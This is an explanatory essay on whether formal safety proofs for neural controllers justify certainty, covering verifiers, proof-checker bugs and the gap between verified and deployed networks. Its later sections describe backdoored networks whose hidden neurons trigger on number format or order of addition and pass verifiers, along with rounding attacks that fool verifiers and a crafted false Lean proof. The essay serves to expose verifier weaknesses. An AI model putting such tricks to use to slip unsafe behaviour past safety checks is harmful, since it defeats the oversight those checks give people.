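# Does a Proof of Safety Justify Certainty? Formal Verification, Credence One and Bets on Violations

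## What a safety proof for a learned controller establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, nearly always with a computer's help, to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers first applied it to hardware and conventional software, and researchers have since extended it to learned controllers. These are control policies, usually neural networks, trained to map observations to actions, for example to steer a car or dock a spacecraft. When verification succeeds, the result is a theorem that the controller never brings the vehicle into a collision, whichever of infinitely many states it starts from. Test drives cannot establish this because they sample only finitely many states.

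Suppose someone has proved that a controller never crashes. Should a person who accepts the proof bet any sum, at any odds, that it won't crash? The question concerns credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who risks 99 units to win one by betting against a crash breaks even on average if the probability of safety is 0.99. At odds of a million to one, the break-even probability is about 0.999999. No finite odds correspond to a credence of exactly 1, so on the usual reckoning a person with that credence should take the bet at any odds, though philosophers dispute whether it really commits a bettor to so much. Whether a safety proof justifies a credence of 1 depends first on what exactly it proves.

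A network by itself cannot collide with anything. The closed loop can: the controller and its environment together, in which each action changes the next observation. In symbols,

x′ = f(x, π(x), w).

Here x is the current state (for a car, its speed and the gap ahead), π is the controller, π(x) is the action it outputs, and f gives the next state x′. The disturbance w stands for whatever else acts on the vehicle, such as wind or a slope, and the model restricts it to a set W. A safety property states that the loop never reaches a defined bad state, whichever disturbances in W occur. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) defines a violation as a finite trajectory that ends in a bad state. A crash can therefore settle a bet on a violation at a definite time, but no finite record can refute a claim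 that the car will eventually reach its destination.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a safety property or find a counterexample. It is sound if every property it reports as proved holds for the model. A sound verifier can still fail to answer in many cases, and verifiers for neural networks often return "unknown".

### Reachable sets and barriers

One way to prove safety is to compute a set that contains every state the loop can reach, and to check that it contains no bad state. For nonlinear dynamics and neural networks, the exact set is generally infeasible to compute, so the verifier computes a larger set that contains it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, describes how to do this from a box of initial states, such as all combinations of a gap between 60 and 70 m and a speed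 between 15 and 20 m/s. The verifier bounds every operation in the network and in f from above and below by linear functions, and combines these into guaranteed limits on the next state. These limits form a new box, from which the verifier repeats the calculation. Each box contains every state that is possible at that step and usually some that are not. If no box contains a bad state, the loop is safe for as many steps as the verifier has computed.

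The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, illustrates the source of the slack. It outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. On the interval from −1 to 1, the lowest straight line that stays above it is 0.5x + 0.5. At x = 0, the line is at 0.5 but the true output is 0. Cutting the interval at 0 removes the slack, because the ReLU is a straight line on each half. α,β-CROWN makes cuts of this kind (branch and bound), processing tens of thousands of sub-boxes at a time until all of them pass, it finds a counterexample or the time budget runs out.

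The slack also accumulates in a closed loop. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the network's output at one step influences its input at the next, so slack in one box enlarges the next box. After enough steps, the box may overlap a bad state that no trajectory of the model reaches. The verifier then can't prove the controller safe, but the overlap doesn't show that the controller is dangerous.

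The other method looks for a certificate, a function of the state whose behaviour rules out any passage from safe to unsafe, instead of following the loop through time. One such certificate is a barrier function h, which is non-negative on a safe region and negative outside it. In continuous time, Li and colleagues require the rate of change of h along the trajectory to be at least −αh everywhere in the region, for some fixed α > 0. Deep inside the region, h may fall fast. Near the edge, where h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a trajectory that starts inside never leaves. The verifier checks one inequality over one region, and the conclusion holds for unlimited time. Mandal and colleagues point out that this avoids the fresh copy of the network that a naive analysis over time needs for every step.

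A common way to find h is to train it as a second neural network and feed the verifier's counterexamples back into training until none remain. Zikelic (2025), in *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, describes this loop for environments whose disturbances follow a known probability distribution, where the theorem itself contains a probability. His certificate is never negative, starts at 1 or less, decreases on average at each step until the system reaches its goal, and must be at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. For p = 0.99 that threshold is 100, and a quantity that behaves this way has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching it. Even someone certain of every premise could conclude only that the probability of safety is at least 0.99. The question about betting at any odds arises more directly for theorems without such a probability, which exclude the unsafe states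 for every disturbance in W.

### Which controllers verifiers can handle

The learned controllers these proofs cover are small. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability methods at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable. Zikelic's experiments used policy networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, and he listed scalability as work in progress. Verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs and similar components, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

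The number of state variables also matters. Halving each side of a box ten times produces about a million boxes if the state has two variables, but about 10¹⁸ if it has six. Verifiers split boxes more efficiently than that, but there is still pressure to keep the number of variables low. Everett listed camera and lidar input among the open problems in 2021, and the 2026 tutorial still represents the controller as π(x), a function of the state itself. A proof is realistic for a network that receives a speed and a distance, but much harder for one that receives video, because the model would also need a description of what the camera can show.

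Researchers have responded partly by changing what they verify. Li and colleagues report that training against the verifier's own bounds produced a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that can be represented exactly as logic circuits, which avoids most of the difficulty of bounding a network over continuous inputs. The work on motion planners leaves the large network unverified and puts a small verified tracking controller between it and the vehicle. The theorem there depends on the small controller, so "the learned controller is verified" would be a loose description. The field is active enough to have a category in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes.

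### A braking theorem

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its network receives the gap and the speed. A verifier has proved that the network commands full braking at every gap of 45 m or less and every speed up to 20 m/s. This proof covers only the network.

The rest of the proof is elementary mechanics. Suppose the brakes take hold at most 0.1 s after the gap reaches 45 m. At 20 m/s, the car covers at most 2 m in that time. A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which is at most 400/10 = 40 m if a is at least 5 m/s². The car therefore stops within 2 + 40 = 42 m, at least 3 m short of the obstacle.

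The same result follows from a barrier function. Let d be the gap and set h = d − v²/10, which is the gap minus the distance the car needs in order to stop at 5 m/s². When the brakes take hold, d is at least 43 and v at most 20, so h is at least 3. From then on d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate a, which gives

dh/dt = −v + 2va/10 = v(a/5 − 1).

This is never negative as long as a is at least 5. So h stays at 3 or above, and since v²/10 cannot be negative, the gap also stays at 3 m or above. On a wet road a may drop below 5, and then the argument fails because the expression can be negative.

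Written out in full, the theorem is a conditional. If

- the gap is at least 45 m at the start,
- the obstacle does not move,
- the car's speed never exceeds 20 m/s,
- the gap and speed that the network receives are the true ones,
- the brakes take hold within 0.1 s of the gap reaching 45 m, and
- the car then decelerates at 5 m/s² or more until it stops,

then the car, under the modelled network, never hits the obstacle. "The controller is proved never to crash" is shorthand for this sentence, and the shorthand leaves out everything between "if" and "then".

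Published theorems have the same form. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove that a car following another in a single lane never collides with it, however long the trip. They assume, among other things, that the car reacts at least every T seconds, that a minimum braking force is always available, that the speed and braking of the car in front are limited, and that the car starts in a state from which it can still stop safely. Their proof also uses the stopping distance v²/2a. The controller may choose any acceleration, provided that a fallback brakes the car whenever the choice fails a safety check.

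The trained networks did not pass verification on their own. One, with two layers of 16 neurons, had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs behind a car that braked hard. Yet the verifier found 11,059 regions of states in which the network's action broke the safety condition, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. An earlier network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs behind a braking car, and in none once the fallback could override it. These results are a good argument for proof over testing. They also show why it matters which system the theorem describes, since the model was provably safe with the fallback but the network was unsafe without it.

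### From the theorem to the car

Anyone who uses the braking theorem to conclude that a particular car will not hit the obstacle relies on three separate claims: the theorem is true, the car runs the controller in the model, and the world meets the theorem's premises. If all three hold, the car will not hit the obstacle.

The proof is direct and very strong evidence that the theorem is true, though not quite conclusive. The main car-following proof by Prebet and colleagues has 21,068 steps, which their software completed in under 15 seconds. Nobody is going to read them all, so confidence in the proof depends partly on confidence in the software, and a verifier with a programming error can report a false statement as proved.

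Whether the running controller matches the model depends on the particular installation. In the same case study, the written specification defined "brake" as an action that always slows a moving car, but the agents supplied with the simulator used a setting in which "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and accelerate. A theorem about the specified action would have been true but irrelevant to those agents. No proof about the specification could have exposed the discrepancy, which the team found by examining the agents manually.

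The simulator also provides an example of a false premise about the world. When the team replayed the verifier's counterexamples for the smaller network, 181 cases in one simulation and 40 in another ended in a crash even if the car made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes continuous motion, but the simulator moved the cars in coarse time steps, and these spurious crashes disappeared with finer steps. The researchers could attribute this mismatch to the simulator, but a mismatch on a real road would be an error in the model. Everett observes that some gap between design models and deployed systems usually remains.

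A conditional stays true when one of its premises fails, so a crash would refute the theorem only if the running controller was the modelled one and every premise held. A failed premise doesn't guarantee a crash, since the car still stops within about 43 m when it brakes at 4.9 m/s². The probability of a crash is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one of the three claims is false. The proof directly supports only the claim that the theorem is true, and a bettor has to check the installed software, the brakes and the road to assess the other two.

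## Errors in verifiers and proof checkers

The mechanics in the braking theorem are easy to check by hand, but the theorem's other half, the claim about when the network brakes, covers infinitely many inputs, so a bettor has to rely on a verifier for it. How far should a bettor trust the verifier's report that the theorem holds for the model?

### Trust in a small kernel

Designers of proof assistants, programs for writing proofs that a computer checks, faced this problem in the 1970s. Their usual answer goes back to Edinburgh LCF, whose design Lawrence Paulson describes in *50 years of proof assistants*. In LCF, a theorem is a special type of value that only one small part of the program, the kernel, can create. Each of the kernel's few operations corresponds to a rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and produces the theorem "B". The rest of the system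 can be enormous and badly written, but its errors can only stop it from finding a proof, because it can't create a theorem without the kernel.

Lean, a newer proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, divides the work similarly. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes a large outer layer that translates what a person or an AI writes into a minimal logical language, and a small kernel that checks the translation step by step. LCF's designers were glad to avoid storing whole proofs, but Lean can export them so that a separately written program can recheck them. KeYmaera X, which Prebet and colleagues used to prove their car-following theorem, also has a small kernel.

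A kernel shrinks the trusted base, which is everything the guarantee depends on but nobody has proved correct. The trusted base still includes the kernel itself, the compiler that translated it and the computer that runs it.

### Wrong answers from neural-network verifiers

Most neural-network verifiers have no kernel. A single wrong bound can invalidate the answer of a tool such as α,β-CROWN, so the trusted base includes all the code that computes bounds, splits boxes and tracks the results. Anyone can confirm a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a "verified" result usually comes with nothing to inspect.

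Rounding can make a verifier report a false result. Near 10¹⁷, neighbouring numbers in the standard 64-bit format are 16 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁷ and then subtracts 10¹⁷ gets 0. It gets 1 if it subtracts first. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited such errors to fool a complete verifier, which is one that always finds the right answer given enough time and exact arithmetic. They built networks whose true robustness to small input changes was radically different from the figure the verifier computed. They also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's behaviour, and the verifier missed it. A very small perturbation of the weights defeated this attack, but they conjectured that others were possible.

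Floating-point error can make a verifier's result wrong even when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) took networks that others had trained and found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results. A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding bounds outward, which makes it somewhat slower and its bounds somewhat looser. Rounding in the network as it runs has to be handled separately.

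VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, publishes a record of errors. The organisers count a "verified" answer as wrong when another tool has produced a valid counterexample, and their published results include such cases. Under the 2024 rules, a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, so it gained on average by answering whenever its probability of being right exceeded 150/160, or about 0.94. The penalty is large enough to discourage guessing, but this threshold is far below the reliability needed for a bet at a million to one. The record also omits every error for which no competitor found a counterexample.

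*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of networks with planted counterexamples. The networks were trained to go wrong at certain chosen inputs and to resist the usual search methods everywhere else. A competitor's search would probably miss the counterexamples, but because they are known to exist, any verifier that declares such a network safe has made a mistake. The benchmark exposed real bugs in leading verifiers, as well as bugs the team had inserted deliberately. A verifier that passes may still be unsound on other networks.

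A more fundamental remedy is to make the verifier output a proof. Suppose the claim is that a ReLU with input x between −1 and 1 always has an output y below 1.5. The verifier assumes that y ≥ 1.5 and splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, then y = x, and adding up the constraints 1.5 ≤ y, y = x and x ≤ 1 gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false. If x is zero or negative, then y = 0, which gives 1.5 ≤ 0, also false. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like these. The verifier only has to write down the cases and the weights, and a much simpler program can do the sums.

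*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof production to the verifier Marabou. On networks for airborne collision avoidance, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes work on a checker for these proofs that avoids rounding by using exact arithmetic. With such a checker, users mostly need to trust a small logical program instead of a large numerical one. But the collision-avoidance networks had only 300 neurons each, and a proof has to cover every case the verifier split off, so the approach needs more computation on problems that are already hard.

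General-purpose solvers have the same weakness. Many verification tools rely on cvc5, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in the solver could invalidate the verification of cryptographic programs. The company found the bug while testing its own verifier.

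### The kernel bugs of 2026

Kernels have bugs too, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers for many years, until a short spike in 2026.

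On 22 July, the Lean developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to get any statement accepted. The practical damage was limited because such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs whose authors may be dishonest.

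Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

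The proof was wrong, and on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts a proof of False will also accept a proof of any other statement, including that a controller never crashes. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. According to Lean's (2026) notes on the fix, this bug also worked against comparator, unlike the bug of 22 July.

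*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, excerpts at length de Moura's account of the incident, which traces the failure to two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel omitted a check on part of one complicated kind of definition. The old nanoda made that check but failed to verify a name elsewhere. The proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression the kernel never inspected. Both mistakes were programming errors, and neither pointed to a flaw in Lean's logic.

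More fixes followed. Lean's (2026) notes for the 10 August release list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected people who used comparator, unless they also ran an external checker. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that even a correct kernel would not be enough. It includes a screenshot in which Lean marks a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault in a text-handling function outside the kernel.

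Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson's response to the Collatz affair, acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, and that someone might discover a monstrous new one tomorrow. There has even been a wager on Lean's soundness.

### Whether independent checkers multiply confidence

The standard defence against a faulty checker is to use several. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the reasoning: programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a false proof gets past both with a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. In general,

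P(both err) = P(first errs) × P(second errs, given that the first errs).

The second factor is 1/1,000 only if the first checker's mistakes carry no information about the second's.

Shared code or a shared design can make that false. Mario Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July, because it handles those definitions with a port of the official method. For a proof that exploits this bug, the second factor is close to 1, and adding lean4lean provides almost no protection.

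The nanoda case is more troubling because the two bugs were unrelated. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake would almost never trigger both in the same proof, but someone who wants both checkers to accept a false proof can look for a bug in each and combine them. The figure of 1/1,000 applies to proofs that people write without regard to the checkers' bugs, not to a proof that somebody has selected because it passes. Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, as slides from Lean (2026) note, but a proof built to pass both produces no disagreement.

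Extra checkers still help against a prover who searches for errors, but much less. The benefit then depends on the probability that each checker has a bug the prover can find. If that probability is 10% for each checker, and independent, the probability that both have such a bug is 1%. This is ten times lower than for a single checker, but ten thousand times higher than one in a million. De Moura similarly concluded from the Collatz case that checking with a second kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the report about Lean.

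Even the 10% figures may not be independent, because the same advance in AI makes bugs in every checker easier to find. Breitner suggested that the two bugs were found so close together because of strong new models. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that his model had seen the nanoda report.

Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. In a Lean community discussion in 2025, months before the Collatz case, Violeta Hernández expressed exceedingly high confidence in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which many people have scrutinised. But she regretted that Lean could offer no guarantee in adversarial situations.

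Verification of learned controllers may fall between these cases. A training loop that adjusts a network until the verifier finds no more counterexamples is also a search for a network the verifier will accept. The loop is not designed to exploit bugs, but it stops at any network the verifier accepts, including an unsafe one accepted by mistake. The verifier's error rate could therefore be higher on networks from such a loop than on networks chosen at random. Checking the final network with a second verifier that was not used in training would be a better test than running the first one again.

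### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner concluded from the events of that summer that Lean needed a checker proved never to accept a false statement. He first tried a program that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system of set theory, much as a proof-producing verifier justifies each answer, but the bookkeeping made it too slow. He then turned to a checker that could be proved correct once, for all inputs.

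The result was con-leche, which de Moura (2026) announced on 15 October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. False has no such interpretation. If the theorem holds, con-leche's checking algorithm cannot contain programming mistakes like those in the July kernels, and the logic it implements cannot contain a hidden contradiction.

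The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent, and con-leche could still go wrong through a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime system. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the program into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug that affects both is very unlikely. But because they share an algorithm, con-ron adds little protection against a mistake in the theorem about that algorithm. The argument is also partly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a false correctness proof. This would matter only if con-leche also contained a real error and a false proof submitted to con-leche exploited it.

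### The Riemann hypothesis

A large test of proof checkers came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which is too much for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

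One day later, the organisations around Lean declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked, following four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before.

They first checked the statement of the theorem. A flawless proof of something easier would not establish the Riemann hypothesis, so it mattered that Alpöge had not written the definition himself. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and it is short: if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

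Dozens of people also compiled the code and obtained the same export file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* mentions another rebuild, on a machine without a network connection, that reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes. These matching files made it unlikely that a hardware fault or a doctored file caused the result.

Sutherland (2026) recorded the remaining check, of the proof itself, in a public log at MIT, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. Lean's kernel accepted each of the 175,187 modules. Nanoda took 28 minutes to check the full export, and con-leche took just over three. Lean4lean, which checked the modules one at a time, reached its default step limit on five of them and accepted those five after Sutherland raised the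 limit.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, with no code that could interfere with them. This precaution was justified because Sutherland compiled the source with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-handling fault that Trail of Bits had found. A tick mark on the screen would therefore have been weak evidence by itself.

Some details of the record are unresolved. According to Sutherland's log of 20 November, the versions of con-leche and con-ron in the current Lean release declined the proof because they did not support one type of definition it used. A newer con-leche accepted it. The communities' statement the next day listed con-ron and the official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export, but ENTER.CO reported that two runs of the official kernel were still in progress on 22 November. That kernel had by then accepted every module separately, so a rejection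 of the whole would have been surprising.

Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This is some reason to suspect that the prover's errors and the checker's errors are correlated. However, other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean, and many people had looked for bugs in the official kernel over the summer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). To pass all these programs, a false proof would need to exploit a separate fault in each or one fault that they all shared. The false Collatz proof had to pass only one current checker and one outdated one.

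Individual mathematicians were more reserved than the joint statement. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the probability of a problem at about zero. For comparison, twelve referees spent four years on a conventional proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and declared themselves 99% certain. Thomas Hales, who wrote that proof, was dissatisfied and spent 2003 to 2014 on a machine-checked version. The evidence for the Riemann proof supports a credence much higher than 0.99, but it doesn't provide a figure for the remaining risk or a reason to set it at exactly zero.

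According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The listing reflected the prize rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, rather than doubt about the checks.

### From numbers to machines

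The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about numbers, so it is true if its formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it and a proof of that statement is valid. To establish that a car won't hit an obstacle, the same two conditions must hold, and the car must also run the modelled controller on a road that satisfies the proof's premises.

It is harder to define a machine accurately than a mathematical conjecture. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines and uses concepts that mathematicians have studied for more than a century. A model of a car has to describe its sensors, brakes and surroundings, and no library contains a definition of a wet road that experts agree on. Even software is much harder to define precisely than mathematics. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must specify how a program should behave before anyone can verify it, and that designers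 can't anticipate everything that happens once people use it.

Hardware can also break a guarantee even when the proof is correct. Coopersmith (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secret data by exploiting the way processors execute instructions before checking whether they should. Formal proofs did not prevent these attacks because the processors behaved differently from the models used in the proofs.

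As proof checkers improve, these other links account for a larger share of the risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the braking theorem is false, and a one-in-10,000 chance that the brakes deliver less than 5 m/s² on a particular day. The probability that either happens is at most 0.000100001. A perfect proof checker would reduce that bound only to 0.0001.

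## Differences between the verified controller and the one that runs

Even if the braking theorem is true and every checker accepts it, it describes the network as a mathematical function that adds and multiplies exactly. The car runs the network as a program on a chip, which rounds almost every result and relies on a compiler, an operating system and drivers that the theorem doesn't cover. A bettor needs to know whether the property proved for the function also holds for the program.

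### Sums that depend on their order

The earlier example with 10¹⁷ showed that the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the steps. In the 32-bit format, the usual one in machine-learning software, this starts at much smaller numbers. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, the format can represent only every second whole number, and the usual rule rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216. This gives

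(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, but

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218.

Both are legitimate ways to compute the same sum. The rounding errors in the previous section came mostly from the verifier. Here, the verifier may calculate correctly but analyze a different program from the one that runs in the car.

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, often hundreds of them, in an order that programmers rarely choose. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small processors and combines the partial results. The split can change with the hardware or with the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists further causes. Libraries have several algorithms for the same operation, and the one used can vary from run to run. Some frameworks merge neighbouring layers to save time, and the standard mathematical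 libraries don't always round correctly.

The paper calls the resulting mismatch the "implementation gap". Most verifiers read a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format. Engineers convert the trained network to ONNX, often by hand, then prove a property of the copy and assume the original shares it. But the file doesn't specify the order in which to add numbers, and the format has no formal definition. Its documentation explains convolution, the main operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematics. Two programmers could follow the same file faithfully and write programs that produce different outputs. A working group has begun to draft a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

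The size of these differences in practice is harder to establish. The paper cites a comparison of image-recognition systems in which accuracy differed by 6% between platforms, but that figure includes the effects of camera noise and image processing as well as arithmetic.

There is also an "embedding gap" between the numbers a network handles and the physical quantities they stand for. The car's software must turn a sensor reading into a distance in metres, scale it to the range the network saw in training, and turn the output into a brake command. A complete proof therefore has three steps: the network has some property, any network with that property behaves correctly once the conversions are added, and any component that behaves this way keeps the whole system safe. Suppose the braking network expects the distance in metres divided by 100, but the software skips the division. At 45 m,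 the network then receives 45 instead of 0.45, and a theorem about inputs up to 0.45 does not cover that input. According to the paper, Vehicle was the only known language that supported proofs across this gap as of early 2025.

### Early attacks through rounding

Jia and Rinard were the first to exploit rounding systematically against verified networks. They targeted two small image classifiers and the verifier MIPVerify. The property being verified was robustness, meaning that no change smaller than a set limit alters the network's answer for an image.

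They began with an image that MIPVerify had certified as robust and darkened it until the certificate almost failed. They then had the verifier find the permitted variation of the image that came closest to changing the answer. Finally, they randomly changed the pixels of that variation, by no more than 0.0000002 at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, until the running network gave a different answer.

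They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations of convolution from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. With Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, 32 of 64 attempts succeeded, compared with 8 of 64 for ordinary matrix multiplication on a GPU, even though the weights and the verifier's claims were the same.

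Jia and Rinard argued that a safety margin, such as claiming only 0.09999 when a verifier has certified changes of up to 0.1, cannot guarantee safety. A network can magnify rounding errors by an arbitrary factor, so no fixed margin is enough for every network. Slack does help with ordinary networks, however. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original images from one dataset but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certificates for them. The researchers had to build a network specifically to make CROWN produce one.

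### Backdoors triggered by the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the problem is general. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness, which the leading verifiers aim for, does not guarantee practical soundness.

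A verifier's interval can exclude the controller's actual output if the two add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a verifier uses single-precision interval arithmetic, which rounds bounds outward, and adds 1 and 1 first, then 16,777,216. Every step is exact, so both bounds equal the correct sum, 16,777,218. A chip that starts with the large number rounds away each 1 and outputs 16,777,216, which lies outside the interval.

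More sophisticated methods, including the one in α,β-CROWN, reduce to interval arithmetic when they are only adding constants, so they have the same weakness. Some verifiers add an allowance for rounding at each step. That allowance covers this example, but it fails if there are nine 1s instead of two.

The paper also proves that the verifier's interval contains the machine's output if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order along with the machine's precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, like neural-network verification.

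Researchers have built networks that exploit the difference between the verified controller and the one that runs. Each has a few extra neurons whose sum depends on the number format or the order of addition, and that sum determines whether the network gives its normal answers or wrong ones. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which is triggered by an unusual input, this switch depends on the computer running the network and affects every input.

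The host network read handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy. Two modified versions had a backdoor triggered by the number format, one by 32-bit and the other by 64-bit arithmetic. In the triggering format, accuracy fell to 0.11%. Three more versions had a backdoor triggered by the order of addition. The team ran these three in eight environments, which combined two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor (CPU and GPU) and two batch sizes (1 and 10). In PyTorch on a GPU, one version classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. In Flux on a CPU, the same change of batch size had the opposite effect. A tester who used only one of these settings could have missed the backdoor.

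The team gave the networks to eight verifiers, in ten configurations, with 100 test images.

| Backdoor reacts to | Test environments that triggered it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The format chosen by the attacker | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

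When a verifier missed a backdoor, it typically certified 97 of the 100 images as robust, the same number as for the unmodified network. MIPVerify detected the easiest backdoor because the computer it was running on happened to trigger the backdoor. According to the team, the four configurations that caught the harder backdoor also did so by luck.

These experiments show that a network verified by one of these tools is not necessarily safe on every machine. They are weaker evidence about how often deployed networks go wrong. The hidden neurons had very large weights that an inspector would easily notice, although the team suggests ways to disguise them. None of the eight environments triggered the hardest backdoor, so the verifiers failed there only if they are expected to cover every possible order of addition. That standard makes sense when nobody knows how a machine will add, but it is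 stricter than necessary for a car whose manufacturer has fixed the chip and the software.

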